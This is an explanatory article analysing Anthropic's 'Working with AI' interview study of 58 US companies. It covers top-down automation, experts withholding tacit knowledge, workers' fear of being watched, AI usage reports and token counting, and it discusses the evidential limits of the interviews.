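# How pressure from leaders to adopt AI can make workers feel watched: Anthropic's "Working with AI" study

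## What Anthropic studied and what its interviews can show

When leaders pick a process and order employees to automate it, the people who do that work can start to fear for their jobs, feel watched and withhold the expertise needed to automate it. Companies' most valued uses of AI often involved redesigning who does what, in addition to automation.

Both findings come from Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026. Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a language model that people use to write, program and work through documents. Many businesses pay for their staff to use it. Three members of the company's economics team, Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, wanted to know how businesses are adopting AI, what hinders them, and how employers can reorganize human expertise around models that keep improving. Over two months, they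 held 66 interviews with people at 58 US companies, all Anthropic customers.

Anthropic had already used the method on its own staff. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) described how AI had altered the company's hiring and daily work. The November study covered Anthropic's customers instead of its staff.

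### The interviews and the use cases

The 58 companies were chosen to be varied. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) lists AI-native startups, century-old firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. The interviews were anonymous, which presumably helped people speak freely about their employers and staff.

The study includes 66 interviews at 58 companies, so at most eight companies gave more than one interview and at least 50 gave only one. For the companies with one interview, the study has no second account to compare with the first, such as the staff's view of a new system after a manager described how they took to it, or a boss's response to an employee's description of the boss's motives.

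"Working with AI" mostly counts *use cases*, each of which is one application of AI at one company. At a construction company in the study, for example, project managers used to phone every building site each morning, gather news on progress and write a daily report for clients. An *AI agent*, which is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction, can now do this work. The daily report is one use case. If the same company also used Claude to draft contracts, that would be another.

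The interviews yielded roughly 300 use cases, or about five per company. The researchers then coded them, which means they sorted what people said into categories that could be counted. The charts that accompany Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a long account on a Chinese business news site, show the categories. One chart sorts use cases by where the benefit arose. Another places them by how valuable the interviewee said they were and how much the company had changed its organisation along the way. The researchers separately sorted software that people had built with AI by its maker's role and its purpose. Faisal reports that, of the hundred or so programs the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated something people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20 percent replaced software the company already had.

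The percentages count use cases, and use cases from the same company are not independent observations, since they share a management, a workforce and usually a single interviewee. A company also has more weight in the percentages if it has tried AI on more things or if its interviewee describes more of them.

### Three patterns of adoption

Anthropic devotes a chapter each to three ways in which AI enters a company.

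The findings on fear and surveillance come from *top-down automation*, in which leaders choose a process and have AI take over some or all of it. One company in the study, for example, introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, a job human reviewers used to do.

In *bottom-up experimentation*, employees find their own uses for AI, with or without their employer's knowledge. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built a tool to monitor filtration rates. The inspector didn't know the program was written in Python until Claude said so.

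*Reorganisation* means changing roles and workflows so that people and AI divide the work differently. Some companies combined product management, design, development and testing into one job, so one employee could take a product much further alone. At the construction company, the project managers who no longer make the morning calls now spend that time talking to clients about the project's larger problems.

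A company can show more than one pattern. The morning-report agent could well have begun as an order from above, and it became reorganisation when the project managers' jobs changed around it. With about five use cases per company, many of the 58 companies probably show two or all three patterns. The patterns therefore describe ways of introducing AI better than they describe kinds of company, and comparing "top-down firms" with "reorganising firms" would require a classification of firms that is not in the use cases.

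### Who gained

The study's split of use cases by benefit is the nearest it comes to an overall result on who profits from AI at work.

| Where the benefit arose | Share of use cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| More output | 55% | Faster work, better quality, new products |
| Lower costs | 19% | Savings on work the company already did |
| Gains to employees | 7% | Less drudgery and a better experience of work (6%), more rest (1%) |
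| No benefit, or none confirmed | 19% | Uses that had not shown a gain |

These percentages are shares of the use cases in which the interviewee said whether a gain had arisen and where, not shares of workers, interviewees or companies. The 7 percent figure therefore does not mean that 7 percent of employees gained something from AI, or that the other 93 percent gained nothing. Even if all of the roughly 300 use cases qualified for the count, 7 percent would be about 21 of them, and the 1 percent that brought more rest would be three. Two more use cases that brought rest would have raised the 1 percent figure by more than half.

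The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each use case received a single label. But a tool that doubles the speed of a dull task both raises output and spares someone tedious work, and a single-label scheme would record only one of those benefits. A number of the uses labeled as output probably made someone's day better too.

Another limitation is that managers can see output and costs more easily than they can see whether their staff are less tired. Huxiu mentions an executive who had found that employees would rather not say how many hours AI was saving them. When the interviewee is the boss, the count misses any rest that workers take without telling their boss. The 7 percent is therefore probably too low as a measure of how often employees benefit, though it may be a fair measure of how often companies noticed or sought a benefit to employees.

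As the bottom row shows, the number of uses with no confirmed benefit equals the number that cut costs. The customers were paying for the product and talking to its maker, so politeness and the wish to seem like sensible buyers would both lower the first number.

Of the 55 percent of uses labeled "more output", roughly half sped up or extended work that the company was already doing, according to Faisal. The other half improved products and services or created new ones. The difference matters to workers because a company that speeds up existing work can ask the same people to do more of it, while a new service may bring tasks that nobody had before.

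### What the study says about being watched

According to Faisal, the study found that when leaders order automation from above, workers may worry about losing their jobs and fear that their employer is watching them, and the experts whose help the new workflow needs may resist. The surveillance finding concerns what workers might fear and leaves open how many of the companies were monitoring them. Some were, and Huxiu describes a supervisor who begins each day with an AI-written report on how much each worker has done and how many errors each has made.

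Neither Faisal nor Huxiu gives the number of interviewees who described a fear of being watched, though Huxiu gives counts for things much rarer than worry, including the two companies that had eliminated jobs outright through automation and the five that had let go of employees who refused to work with AI. Both accounts present the fear as a theme with examples. That supports saying that some interviewees described it, but not that most workers under top-down automation feel it, and it gives no basis for estimating a share.

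The interviewees' rank matters as much as their number. Both employees and managers were interviewed, but neither account says how many there were of each. The people Huxiu quotes or paraphrases are mostly executives and managers. They include a chief operating officer, a chief technology officer, a law firm's director of operations, a private equity manager, the head of engineering at a health company and several people described only as executives. The others are a paralegal, an employee of a building-materials company, an employee who balked at helping with an automation project and a few people whose rank is unclear. Journalists tend to choose lively quotes, so this selection doesn't prove that the 66 interviewees were mostly senior. But the only person to whom Huxiu attributes a remark about monitoring is also an executive, an engineering leader who said that people must now make their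 work intelligible to the boss's AI agent as well as to the boss.

If the full set of interviews leans the same way, much of the evidence about workers' feelings is second-hand. It still has some value, because managers know whether their staff complained, stalled or quit, and may have heard why. But managers are badly placed to report a fear of managers. Workers who think their supervisor is collecting data on them have good reason not to tell the supervisor, so managers' accounts would understate the problem.

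Leaders could also overstate how threatened their staff felt, because that is a more comfortable explanation for a failed automation project than a bad tool or a poor choice of process. Most of the companies were represented by a single interview, so nobody can check which explanation is right in a given case.

### The two halves of a headline

Many readers will have learned of the study from TechRadar, a technology news site. Cawley (2026) covered it there on 28 November in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*. The article's headline combines a quotation about an approach that was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" with the paraphrase that "leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched".

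The study's structure suggests that the headline combines two separate findings, rather than describing one in which people felt watched because leaders moved their jobs toward what AI cannot do. Anthropic treats reorganisation and top-down automation in separate chapters. Faisal links the shift toward tasks that models cannot do, such as code review and sales judgement, to reorganisation, and presents it as part of what the most valuable uses had in common. He links the fear of surveillance to top-down automation, which belongs with what went wrong.

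A single company could have both moved people toward harder tasks and made them feel watched, since companies can follow more than one pattern. But neither Faisal nor Huxiu connects the two in a particular firm, and nothing in their accounts suggests that the move to harder tasks made people feel watched. Nor does it follow from the headline that redesigning jobs can keep workers from feeling watched. Testing that would require comparing how watched workers felt at companies that automated with and without redesigning jobs.

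### A seller studying its buyers

The study's first limit is its sample. Faisal notes that the researchers chose it for range and did not try to make it representative. Choosing for range means picking companies that differ as much as possible, so that unusual situations turn up. This is useful for finding patterns, but it can't reliably measure how common they are, because one trucking company and one hedge fund count equally in the sample, however many of each there are in the economy.

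The study's most widely repeated figure is that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. If Anthropic had drawn the 58 companies at random from all its American business customers, the usual margin of error on that figure would be about 12 percentage points either way. But Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so no margin of error can be calculated, and the true share could be well outside that range.

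Every company in the sample uses Claude. That leaves out businesses that never bought AI, those that bought only from a competitor, and those that tried Claude and cancelled. The last group would be the most useful for studying failure. Because someone at every company had decided to pay for Claude, pressure from leaders to use AI is probably more common in the sample than among employers at large. Many of the companies also use other AI tools, so the interviewees described AI at work in general rather than the effect of one product.

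The customer study also measures value only by what interviewees say about their own gains. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this weakness in a study of the company's own staff. Employees put their productivity gain from Claude at 50 percent on average, but the researchers cautioned that METR, a nonprofit that does research on AI, had found experienced developers overestimating how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. The researchers could at least compare the staff's estimates with the number of finished code changes per engineer per day, which rose by 67 percent when the engineering organisation adopted Claude's coding tool. They said they could not tell whether the saved time went into more work, checking Claude's output or life outside the office.

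The remaining limit, which outsiders have focused on, is that Anthropic interviewed its own customers. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, calls this "a signal rather than a census", but takes the signal seriously because it fits what at least one other company's finance chief has told investors. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, and the study came out four weeks later, which adds to the worry.

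The sharpest published criticism of Anthropic's motives came a month before the customer study and concerns the company's October report on its own workforce. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays what three researchers told the Guardian for an article of 23 October. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report took the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked the assessment by outside auditors that he would expect. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, mostly objected to what the report describes Anthropic doing, calling it "shortsighted" to hand software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University spoke about the wider labour market, where his research shows that jobs exposed to AI were already doing worse before ChatGPT came out in November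 2022.

Baker, Frank and Posada were not talking about *Working with AI*, and only some of what they said applies to it. Baker objects to one employer's staffing choices. Frank warns against attributing every change in employment to AI, which bears on the hiring figures more than on surveillance. Posada's first point does apply, because all three people who wrote the customer study also wrote the October report, and the company's interest in selling shares had only become more concrete.

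Anthropic's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt some findings than others. It would suit Anthropic to report that AI raises output and that few customers lay people off. The advice to reorganise also suits it, though less obviously, because Anthropic can tell customers disappointed by AI that they have not changed enough around it. Those findings need outside support before anyone relies on them. The finding that automation from above can leave workers insecure and afraid of surveillance is awkward for a company that sells automation, so Anthropic's interest gives little reason to doubt it. Its weak points are the missing count and the likely share of managers among the speakers, both described above.

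### What 66 interviews can establish

A single believable account is enough to show that something happens. If one in twenty of Anthropic's business customers had some practice, a random sample of 58 companies would include at least one that had it about 95% of the time. A sample picked for variety may be more likely to include practices specific to one industry, though the interviewee still has to know about the practice and mention it. The study can therefore show that AI-written reports on individual workers exist in ordinary companies, and that some people connect automation from above with being watched.

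Interviews can also show why people acted as they did. Company records might show that a project stalled in the month when three specialists stopped attending its meetings, but a researcher would have to talk to the specialists to learn that they thought the project would end their jobs. Because people describe events in order, interviews can suggest how one event led to another inside one firm. They can also turn up explanations that a questionnaire's designers would not have thought to list.

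The interviews are much weaker evidence for comparisons, including the study's most optimistic finding, that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganisation. Interviewees judged both how valuable a use was and how much the company had changed for it, and at most companies one person made both judgements in the same conversation. Somebody who has spent months redesigning a department has reason to call the result worthwhile. Companies may also have reorganised only around uses that already looked promising. The pattern may still be real, but testing it would take a measure of value that does not depend on the person who did the reorganising.

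The interviews make it credible that pressure from leaders can make workers fear surveillance, and they give some idea of how. They don't show how many workers feel this fear, how strongly they feel it, or whether it comes from the monitoring itself or from worry about their jobs. Answering those questions would require surveying many workers directly, without going through their managers.

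## Automation ordered from above, and why experts resist it

Most ways an employer can push AI leave employees in charge of their own work. If a company buys Claude for everybody and urges people to try it, they can still ignore it. In training, employees learn how the tool works and then decide what to do with it. If the company requires them to use AI, they can't refuse, but they can usually still choose the tasks. In top-down automation, leaders choose which process to automate, and so decide whether people will keep doing that work at all.

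Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, seems to require its staff to use AI. *Proton CEO* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that Proton would re-interview its staff about their use of AI from 4 November, and that the results might decide who kept their jobs. Proton denies that it is laying people off. Even under heavy pressure, an engineer there may still choose which parts of the job to give to AI, unlike a reviewer whose employer has installed an agent to read every file first.

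### From a chosen process to a higher target

In the study's best-described cases, leaders chose to automate repetitive processes that follow rules. One law firm started by having a senior software developer automate its mailroom. When that worked, the firm told the developer to do the same for conflict checks, which make sure that a new client's interests don't clash with an existing client's.

Somebody then has to explain to the AI how people do the work. Written policy covers part of it. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which experienced workers have but have not written down. For example, a reviewer might know that one regional office always leaves a certain box blank, which is harmless, while the same blank from anyone else usually means trouble. An agent with only the policy would treat both files alike. This is why, as Huxiu reports, companies often need the experts themselves to write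 the prompts (the model's instructions) and design the workflow.

They also need the experts to judge what comes out. The reviewer reads the agent's decisions, marks the bad ones and explains what is wrong. She will probably discover rules she never thought to mention, because she notices them only when somebody breaks them. Each correction improves the agent and leaves fewer things that only she knows.

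Once the agent works well enough, managers decide what to do with the time it saves. They can raise each worker's target, hire fewer people than planned, or both. They could also let people go home earlier, though hardly any of the uses in Anthropic's study led to more rest. This puts the expert at a disadvantage, because she hands over her knowledge before she learns what the company will do with it.

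### The coffin argument

According to Huxiu's account of the study, one employee told interviewers that cooperating with an automation project would amount to building their own coffin.

The reasoning behind the remark has three premises: the project needs the expert's help, giving that help makes the expert easier to replace, and the employer cannot credibly promise to keep the expert anyway. If all three are true, an expert who wants to keep the job should hold back, however good the tool is and however much the company would gain.

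The first premise is more often true of a group of experts than of any one of them. If ten reviewers know the approval rules and the company needs only one to explain them, nine refusals achieve nothing once the tenth reviewer agrees. The tenth may even benefit by getting to run the new system. Each reviewer has a reason to help, although all ten might be safer if nobody did. But a specialist who alone understands a process can stall a project by refusing to help.

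Some projects also need less expertise than others. The law firm's developer built the conflicts agent in under a week, according to *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an account of the study in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. Lawyers could ask for a check in ordinary language, and the agent ran it using the relevant software. Much of the knowledge was presumably in that software already. A company with years of files can also learn from them how its reviewers tend to decide, whether or not the reviewers cooperate.

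MIT IPC's industry report *Humans in the Loop* (2026) offers the hypothesis that expertise with generative AI matters more than expertise in the field itself, and can help newcomers overtake experienced rivals. If that were generally true, experts would have little knowledge worth withholding. But in Anthropic's interviews, Faisal describes the experts who resisted as the people a company needed to make its workflow function, which suggests that field expertise still matters for at least some projects.

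Whether helping with an automation project makes an expert easier to replace depends on how much of the job the project takes over. At an engineering consultancy in the study, senior engineers were pleased that they no longer had to spend long hours checking work against technical standards. Clients presumably pay for those engineers' judgement, which they still provide. A document reviewer also checks documents against a set of rules, but that task is most of the reviewer's job, so automating it could threaten their position.

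People's fears follow this pattern to some extent. Anthropic's *81k economics* compares how threatened people feel with their occupation's exposure, roughly how much of the occupation's work people already do with AI. Respondents in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Claude classified the answers, counting people as threatened if they said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or was likely to soon.

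Perceived threat rises more gradually with exposure than the threefold gap suggests. Each 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the share of people who feel threatened, so a 50-point difference in exposure corresponds to a difference of only 6.5 points. The comparison also covers only what people expect to happen to them, so it can't show that experts who help with automation lose their jobs more often than experts who refuse.

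Some employers have started to value expertise differently. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge, which is a disadvantage for workers whose main asset is knowing the rules. Neely reports that one company in the customer study decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves.

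Employers do have reasons to keep their experts, though. Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI. *The Pulse*, the Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, points out in discussing Meta that very small teams lose a lot of personal knowledge at once and have nobody to step in when one member is on holiday and another is ill. An agent built on last year's rules also needs somebody who can tell when the rules have changed. But the company may need fewer such people than before, and no individual expert knows whether she will be kept.

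An employer's promise is weak here because the employee has to hand over the knowledge first, and the company then has less reason to keep its word. The manager who made the promise may have left by then. In the United States, where all 58 companies operate, most employers can also dismiss people without giving a reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the promise matters. Suppose losing her job would cost an expert $60,000, and she thinks helping with the project would raise her chance of losing it from 5 to 25 percent. Helping would then cost her $12,000 on average, which a bonus or a more pleasant job would have to offset. If she fully believed a promise that helping would not put her at greater risk, that cost would fall to zero. If she thought the company had an even chance of keeping the promise, the cost would be $6,000.

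A company can make a credible promise to workers by writing a guarantee or a large severance payment into a contract, but employers often promise nothing definite. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and management at the Wharton School, complains of this in *Making AI Work*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He writes that leaders' urgent messages about AI explain why the company must act now, but leave workers guessing whether efficiency gains will lead to layoffs or growth, and whether the company will reward or punish them for how they use AI. He cites his colleague Andrew Carton's finding that statements about performance and profits don't motivate workers to change, and that workers want a vivid picture of what their work will be like.

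Mixed messages make even a firm assurance hard to believe. Proton denies layoffs, but the headline of Constantin's article about the company quotes its chief executive as saying, "This will be the last year that we hire engineers". Both statements can be true, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anybody. But an engineer who heard both would have good reason to wonder whether layoffs will come later.

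The argument is therefore strongest for an expert who alone knows a process, whose job is mostly that process, and whose employer has made no commitments. It is weak for the senior engineers with their standards checks. Most experts are probably between these cases, so whether they cooperate will depend a good deal on what they believe about their employer.

### When the objection is to more work

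The two cases of resistance that the press describes in most detail don't fit the coffin argument very well. In both, automation left employees with more or harder work, which is enough to explain why they objected.

The first is the law firm's conflicts agent, which took less than a week to build. Lawyers had previously dealt with the complicated cases themselves, but under the new process, according to Liberty Times, those cases went to the staff who handle conflict checks. The staff pushed back, and the firm shelved the agent and returned to its old procedure. The agent failed because it moved a burden from one group of employees to another.

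The second is the company that had an agent check documents against its approval rules. The agent analyses each application and passes its results to a human reviewer, who makes the final check. The company hoped that each reviewer would get through twice as many cases. It also wanted to cut the number of new reviewers it planned to hire the following year by more than 90%.

Accounts differ on whether that second figure was a hope or a decision. Neely writes that the company "cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire" after deploying the agent, while Huxiu and Liberty Times report that the company hoped for both the cut and the doubled output. All three describe a cut in future hires, not the dismissal of nine in ten existing reviewers. If the company had planned to hire 50 people, it would now hire fewer than five.

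Both versions could be right, because a company can revise its hiring plan today and find out only next year whether it can manage with so few people. It would then depend on the reviewers it already has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has 100 reviewers and planned to hire 50 more to handle a growing number of files. If it hires only five, each of the 105 reviewers must get through about 43% more files than before to do the work of 150. At their old pace, the company would be 45 reviewers short.

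With the agent's help, some reviewers could finish a file in two minutes, while others still needed more than ten. One manager asked how the company was supposed to motivate people to do twice as many cases, even if they could, and the company considered handing out gift cards as an incentive.

A hypothetical example shows why it was hard to persuade people to accept the target. If a review used to take ten minutes, a reviewer would finish 48 files in an eight-hour day, and a doubled quota would be 96.

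| Time per file | Hours needed for 48 files | Hours needed for 96 files | Files possible in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.6 | 3.2 | 240 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 8 | 96 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 16 | 48 |

The doubled quota is realistic only for people who can finish a file in five minutes or less. It would leave the fastest reviewers with more than half the day free and require the slowest to work 16 hours. A manager who looked only at the fast reviewers would be right to think the target modest for them, while a slow reviewer would be right to find it absurd.

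The company could reach its goal without giving every reviewer the same quota. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes a file and another takes ten. Together they used to finish 96 files a day, so doubling their output means 192. The slow reviewer can still do 48 in eight hours, and the fast one can do the other 144 in 4.8 hours. But the fast reviewer would then handle three times as many files as her colleague, quite possibly for the same pay. She would also have shown her managers that she could do more, which might bring her a higher target next year, and a gift card would be a small reward for that.

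The two-minute reviews might not be a fair benchmark. The people who finish that quickly may be more skilled with the tool, get simpler files, or approve whatever the agent suggests. In the last case, the slow reviewers are doing the checking that the company kept humans for, and a quota would push them to stop. Managers couldn't tell from the timings they had which explanation was right. To find out, the company would have to give fast and slow reviewers the same files and compare their mistakes.

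Existing reviewers may also have feared for their own jobs, since a company that needs fewer new reviewers may later need fewer existing ones. But leaders would be wrong to attribute all the resistance to this fear, because a job guarantee would not have helped the slow reviewers fit 16 hours of work into a day.

### Dismissing those who refuse

Liberty Times reports that interviewees at five of the 58 companies said their employer had dismissed people who would not adopt AI.

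The count doesn't include how many people each company dismissed or what they had refused to do. An employee might refuse to draft emails with Claude or refuse to teach an agent their own job, and the coffin argument explains only the second refusal. Huxiu describes the dismissed employees as firmly opposed to AI, which sounds more like the first. Some of the five companies may have punished experts who were protecting their jobs, but the figure doesn't show that they did.

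Refusing is the safe option for an expert who isn't threatened with dismissal. Under that threat, an expert who refuses openly may lose the job at once, while one who helps may lose it later or not at all, so it makes sense to appear to help.

An expert can easily appear to help, because an employer can punish only the refusal it notices. She can attend every meeting and write a prompt that handles the ordinary cases but leaves out the exceptions that took her ten years to learn. She is also the person best placed to spot the gap. Threats are therefore much better at getting people to open a tool than at getting them to share tacit knowledge. If the company dismisses her, it loses whatever she hasn't written down.

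### Why leaders press anyway

Leaders have reasons to push AI that don't depend on wanting to cut jobs. One is that giving workers access to it has often not been enough. Businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers, but executives told Peck (2026) that most companies have yet to work out what to do next. Her article for the news site Axios, *AI's anti-change agents*, calls humans a big obstacle to the promised productivity gains. The executives' description suggests that some of those humans are managers, since staff can't fairly be blamed when their company doesn't know what to do with the tools.

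Employees' own projects can also stall without support from leaders. An accountant in Anthropic's study used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' payments into American 401(k) retirement plans reach the right investment funds. The check had required comparing records from dozens of systems and providers, which took up to 80 hours. Colleagues praised the prototype, but an outside contractor still had to build the finished version, and months later nobody was using it. A leader who had made the process a priority might have found the money and people to finish it.

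Competition is another reason leaders order automation from above. Six AI startups in the study estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times their current staff. These are the startups' own guesses, and young companies built around AI have no old process to replace. But leaders of an established competitor could reasonably worry about its costs, and might feel they can't wait for every department to accept AI at its own pace.

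Leaders can also point to results. Wilmers and colleagues found that as AI agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. They also tracked individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. This rules out the explanation that adopters were just better workers to begin with, though people may take up a tool when they have a lot to get done. Anthropic also sells these tools. Even taken at face value, the findings support using AI but offer little evidence on whether ordering people to use it works better than persuading them.

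The best argument for direction from above is that some gains require several groups to change at once. A lawyer can start using Claude to draft letters without asking anybody, but neither a lawyer nor the conflicts staff can decide alone who will handle the complicated cases. Only somebody with authority over both groups can settle that and give the group with the heavier load more people, more pay or fewer other duties in return.

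## What being watched at work means, and what it does to people

Leaders who order an automation project want to know whether it is working, and most of the data they could use to judge it also describes their staff. The number of files finished per hour, for example, measures both the new agent and the reviewer who works with it. Workers know this. In *Can My Boss See This?*, Heil (2026) writes that people in his workshops on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, keep asking him that question. He thinks few of them have anything dishonest to hide, and that they want to know whether the tool is there to help them or to let someone else watch them.

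### Four meanings of "feeling watched"

A worker who says AI makes her feel watched could mean that her employer uses it to measure her output. This is the most familiar kind of *workplace monitoring*, the collection of data on what employees do, how fast and how well, whether or not they know about it. Call centres and warehouses measured workers' output long before language models existed. Employers can now also use AI to grade work that a person used to have to read or listen to.

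She could instead mean that the company counts how much she uses AI. This *usage tracking* is separate from measuring her output, since she could do excellent work without AI or use Claude all day and finish nothing.

Or her manager may rely on an AI agent for news of the team's work, so she has to write down whatever she wants the manager to know. This can change how she works even if nobody scores her. If she solves a customer's problem in a ten-minute phone call and writes nothing down, the agent's summary of her week will probably leave it out.

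A worker may also believe her employer is watching when it isn't. Most employees can't see what their company's software records or who can open the records, so some will guess wrong.

These situations need different responses. Scrapping a ranking of AI use doesn't help someone whose boss checks her error rate every morning. A clear account of what the company can see would reassure a worker who is afraid without cause, but it might make a closely monitored worker feel worse.

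### The cases in Anthropic's interviews

The study's clearest case of measuring output is a supervisor who starts his day with an AI-written report on each worker's output and errors. Heil, who quotes the study's English text, adds that the supervisor runs a team of 12 people who extract information from documents. If somebody slows down, he can ask, "Okay, what happened this hour?"

An hour is a short time over which to judge someone's work, because output varies by chance when some documents are longer or messier than others. If a worker averages 12 documents an hour and her count varies as independent events do (a Poisson distribution), she will finish seven or fewer in about 9% of her hours without slacking. Across 12 such workers on eight-hour days, the supervisor would see eight or nine of these dips a day. Over a 40-hour week she would average 480 documents, and in roughly two weeks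 out of three chance would move that total by less than 5%. From a weekly report, the supervisor would learn more about her work and have far fewer reasons to question her.

At another company in the study, an AI agent scored customer-service transcripts on dozens of aspects of performance and sent the results to a dashboard for managers. An agent can grade every call, while a human supervisor has time to listen to only a few per employee. But the scores came from a two-year-old model, and Heil reports that the managers weren't taking them seriously. If the employees didn't know that, the scores could have worried them despite being of little use to anyone.

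The engineering executive's remark that people now want to "make your work legible to the agents your manager uses" is about being understood. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments simplified forests and villages into things officials could count. The officials gained a view of the whole country but lost much of what local people knew about it.

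An agent that summarises a team's work could go wrong in the same way. It would more easily find the code an engineer submitted than the hour she spent talking a colleague out of a bad design. But a quiet engineer who documents her work well might get credit that used to go to whoever talked most in meetings. Neither Heil nor the Chinese technology site ifanr presents the executive's remark as a complaint.

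Experts face a further disadvantage, because making their work understandable to an AI agent means writing down some of the tacit knowledge needed to automate it. An employee who doubts her employer's intentions therefore has a reason to leave detail out of her notes, even if she doesn't mind her manager knowing what she does.

The study's evidence of fear is more indirect than its evidence of monitoring. According to Heil, executives saw the value of more accurate feedback but also the risk of surveillance, and one spoke of a "panopticon effect". The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards in a central tower could see into every cell, but prisoners could not see whether anyone was in the tower. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *Discipline and Punish* that such prisoners would police themselves.

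Heil applies this to AI at work. He argues that people who can't be sure that nobody will open a report on them may choose safer prompts, try fewer things and keep the messier parts of their work off the record. He admits that he can't know what his participants are thinking. The comparison also has limits, because an employee can ask what the company records or look for another job, though neither is easy for someone who already worries about losing this one. The mechanism requires only that people are uncertain and that being caught would hurt them in some way, and both are common in offices.

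Uncertainty is less likely to explain how people in the two monitored teams felt. Anthropic's usage policy requires employers to disclose monitoring, and Heil reports that the monitoring Anthropic's researchers heard about appeared to comply, though it didn't always involve Claude. If the document team knew about the morning report, its members were right to feel watched, and reassurance would not have helped them.

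### When someone reads a record kept for another reason

Companies often record what employees do with AI for reasons unrelated to managing them. For example, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that criminals sometimes misuse Claude with credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. Many of these customers don't want Anthropic to keep their data, so a new system stores it in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes a test version that flags possible misuse and leaves the customer to investigate the alerts.

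The arrangement protects a company's secrets from its supplier, but it also means that the employer keeps a record of what employees type. Suppose an alert leads a security investigator to open an employee's conversation with Claude. The conversation turns out to be harmless, but further down she has asked for help improving her CV. If the investigator tells her manager instead of closing the file, the company has used a security log to monitor her, although nobody set out to do so.

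Whether a record is surveillance therefore depends at least as much on who reads it later, and what they do with it, as on why the company collected it. The example also shows that an employee's fear of a log isn't groundless just because nobody has opened it, since someone could open it tomorrow. Her fear is groundless only if the company keeps no such record, or if nobody with power over her can get at it.

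Anthropic also sells a product that makes it hard to distinguish tracking use from measuring output. On 28 October 2026, 26 days before it published the customer study, the company released Smart Reports for Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) says the reports show "what work is happening and where".

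InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the news site Mashable, explains how they work. An administrator picks a team, a period of up to 28 days and the Claude products to include. Claude reads a sample of the team's sessions, groups them by type of work, and reports what people were doing, what came of it and what it cost. It also labels some sessions unproductive because they yielded nothing usable or were personal or off topic.

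The product is off until a company enables it, and it hides users' names by default. Personal conversations appear only in totals. A company can choose to attribute sessions to individuals, but the system logs each time someone views the names. Anthropic warns customers against using the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026) lists subjects the tool refuses to answer questions about, including religion, health, union activity and harassment complaints.

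Wilkins (2026) criticises the tool in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*. He points out that managers can sort the work by cost and by what it produced, which lets them judge how efficient their staff seem. He also doubts that the tool keeps workers anonymous, because outsiders had already used ordinary language models to identify people in an earlier dataset that Anthropic had anonymised.

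His headline goes further than the default settings justify, since they show administrators a team's work without names. But hiding names protects people much less in a team of three, where everyone knows who is working on which contract. The warning against judging individuals also doesn't stop a company from doing so. A company that turns on attribution can see who did what, and Anthropic probably won't know if managers use that information when they discuss someone's promotion.

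Smart Reports start with the use of AI, but they also classify what the work produced, so they measure some output too. The more of their job people do through Claude, the closer a report on their AI use comes to being a report on all their work.

Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as training data for AI agents. Meta said that it would not use the data to assess performance. Even if it keeps that promise, employees could still worry that they are helping to train their replacements, since the recordings serve as examples for software that may later do similar work.

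### Counting tokens

AI companies measure use of their models in *tokens*, units of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Businesses frequently pay by the token, so they have a count of how much AI each person uses, whether or not they wanted one. Over 2025 and 2026, several well-known employers started to treat these counts as information about their staff.

Companies started by asking about AI use in performance reviews. In a memo he made public in April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In June, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should be part of how they assessed people. In November, it reported that Meta would make "AI-driven impact" a core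 expectation in its reviews for 2026.

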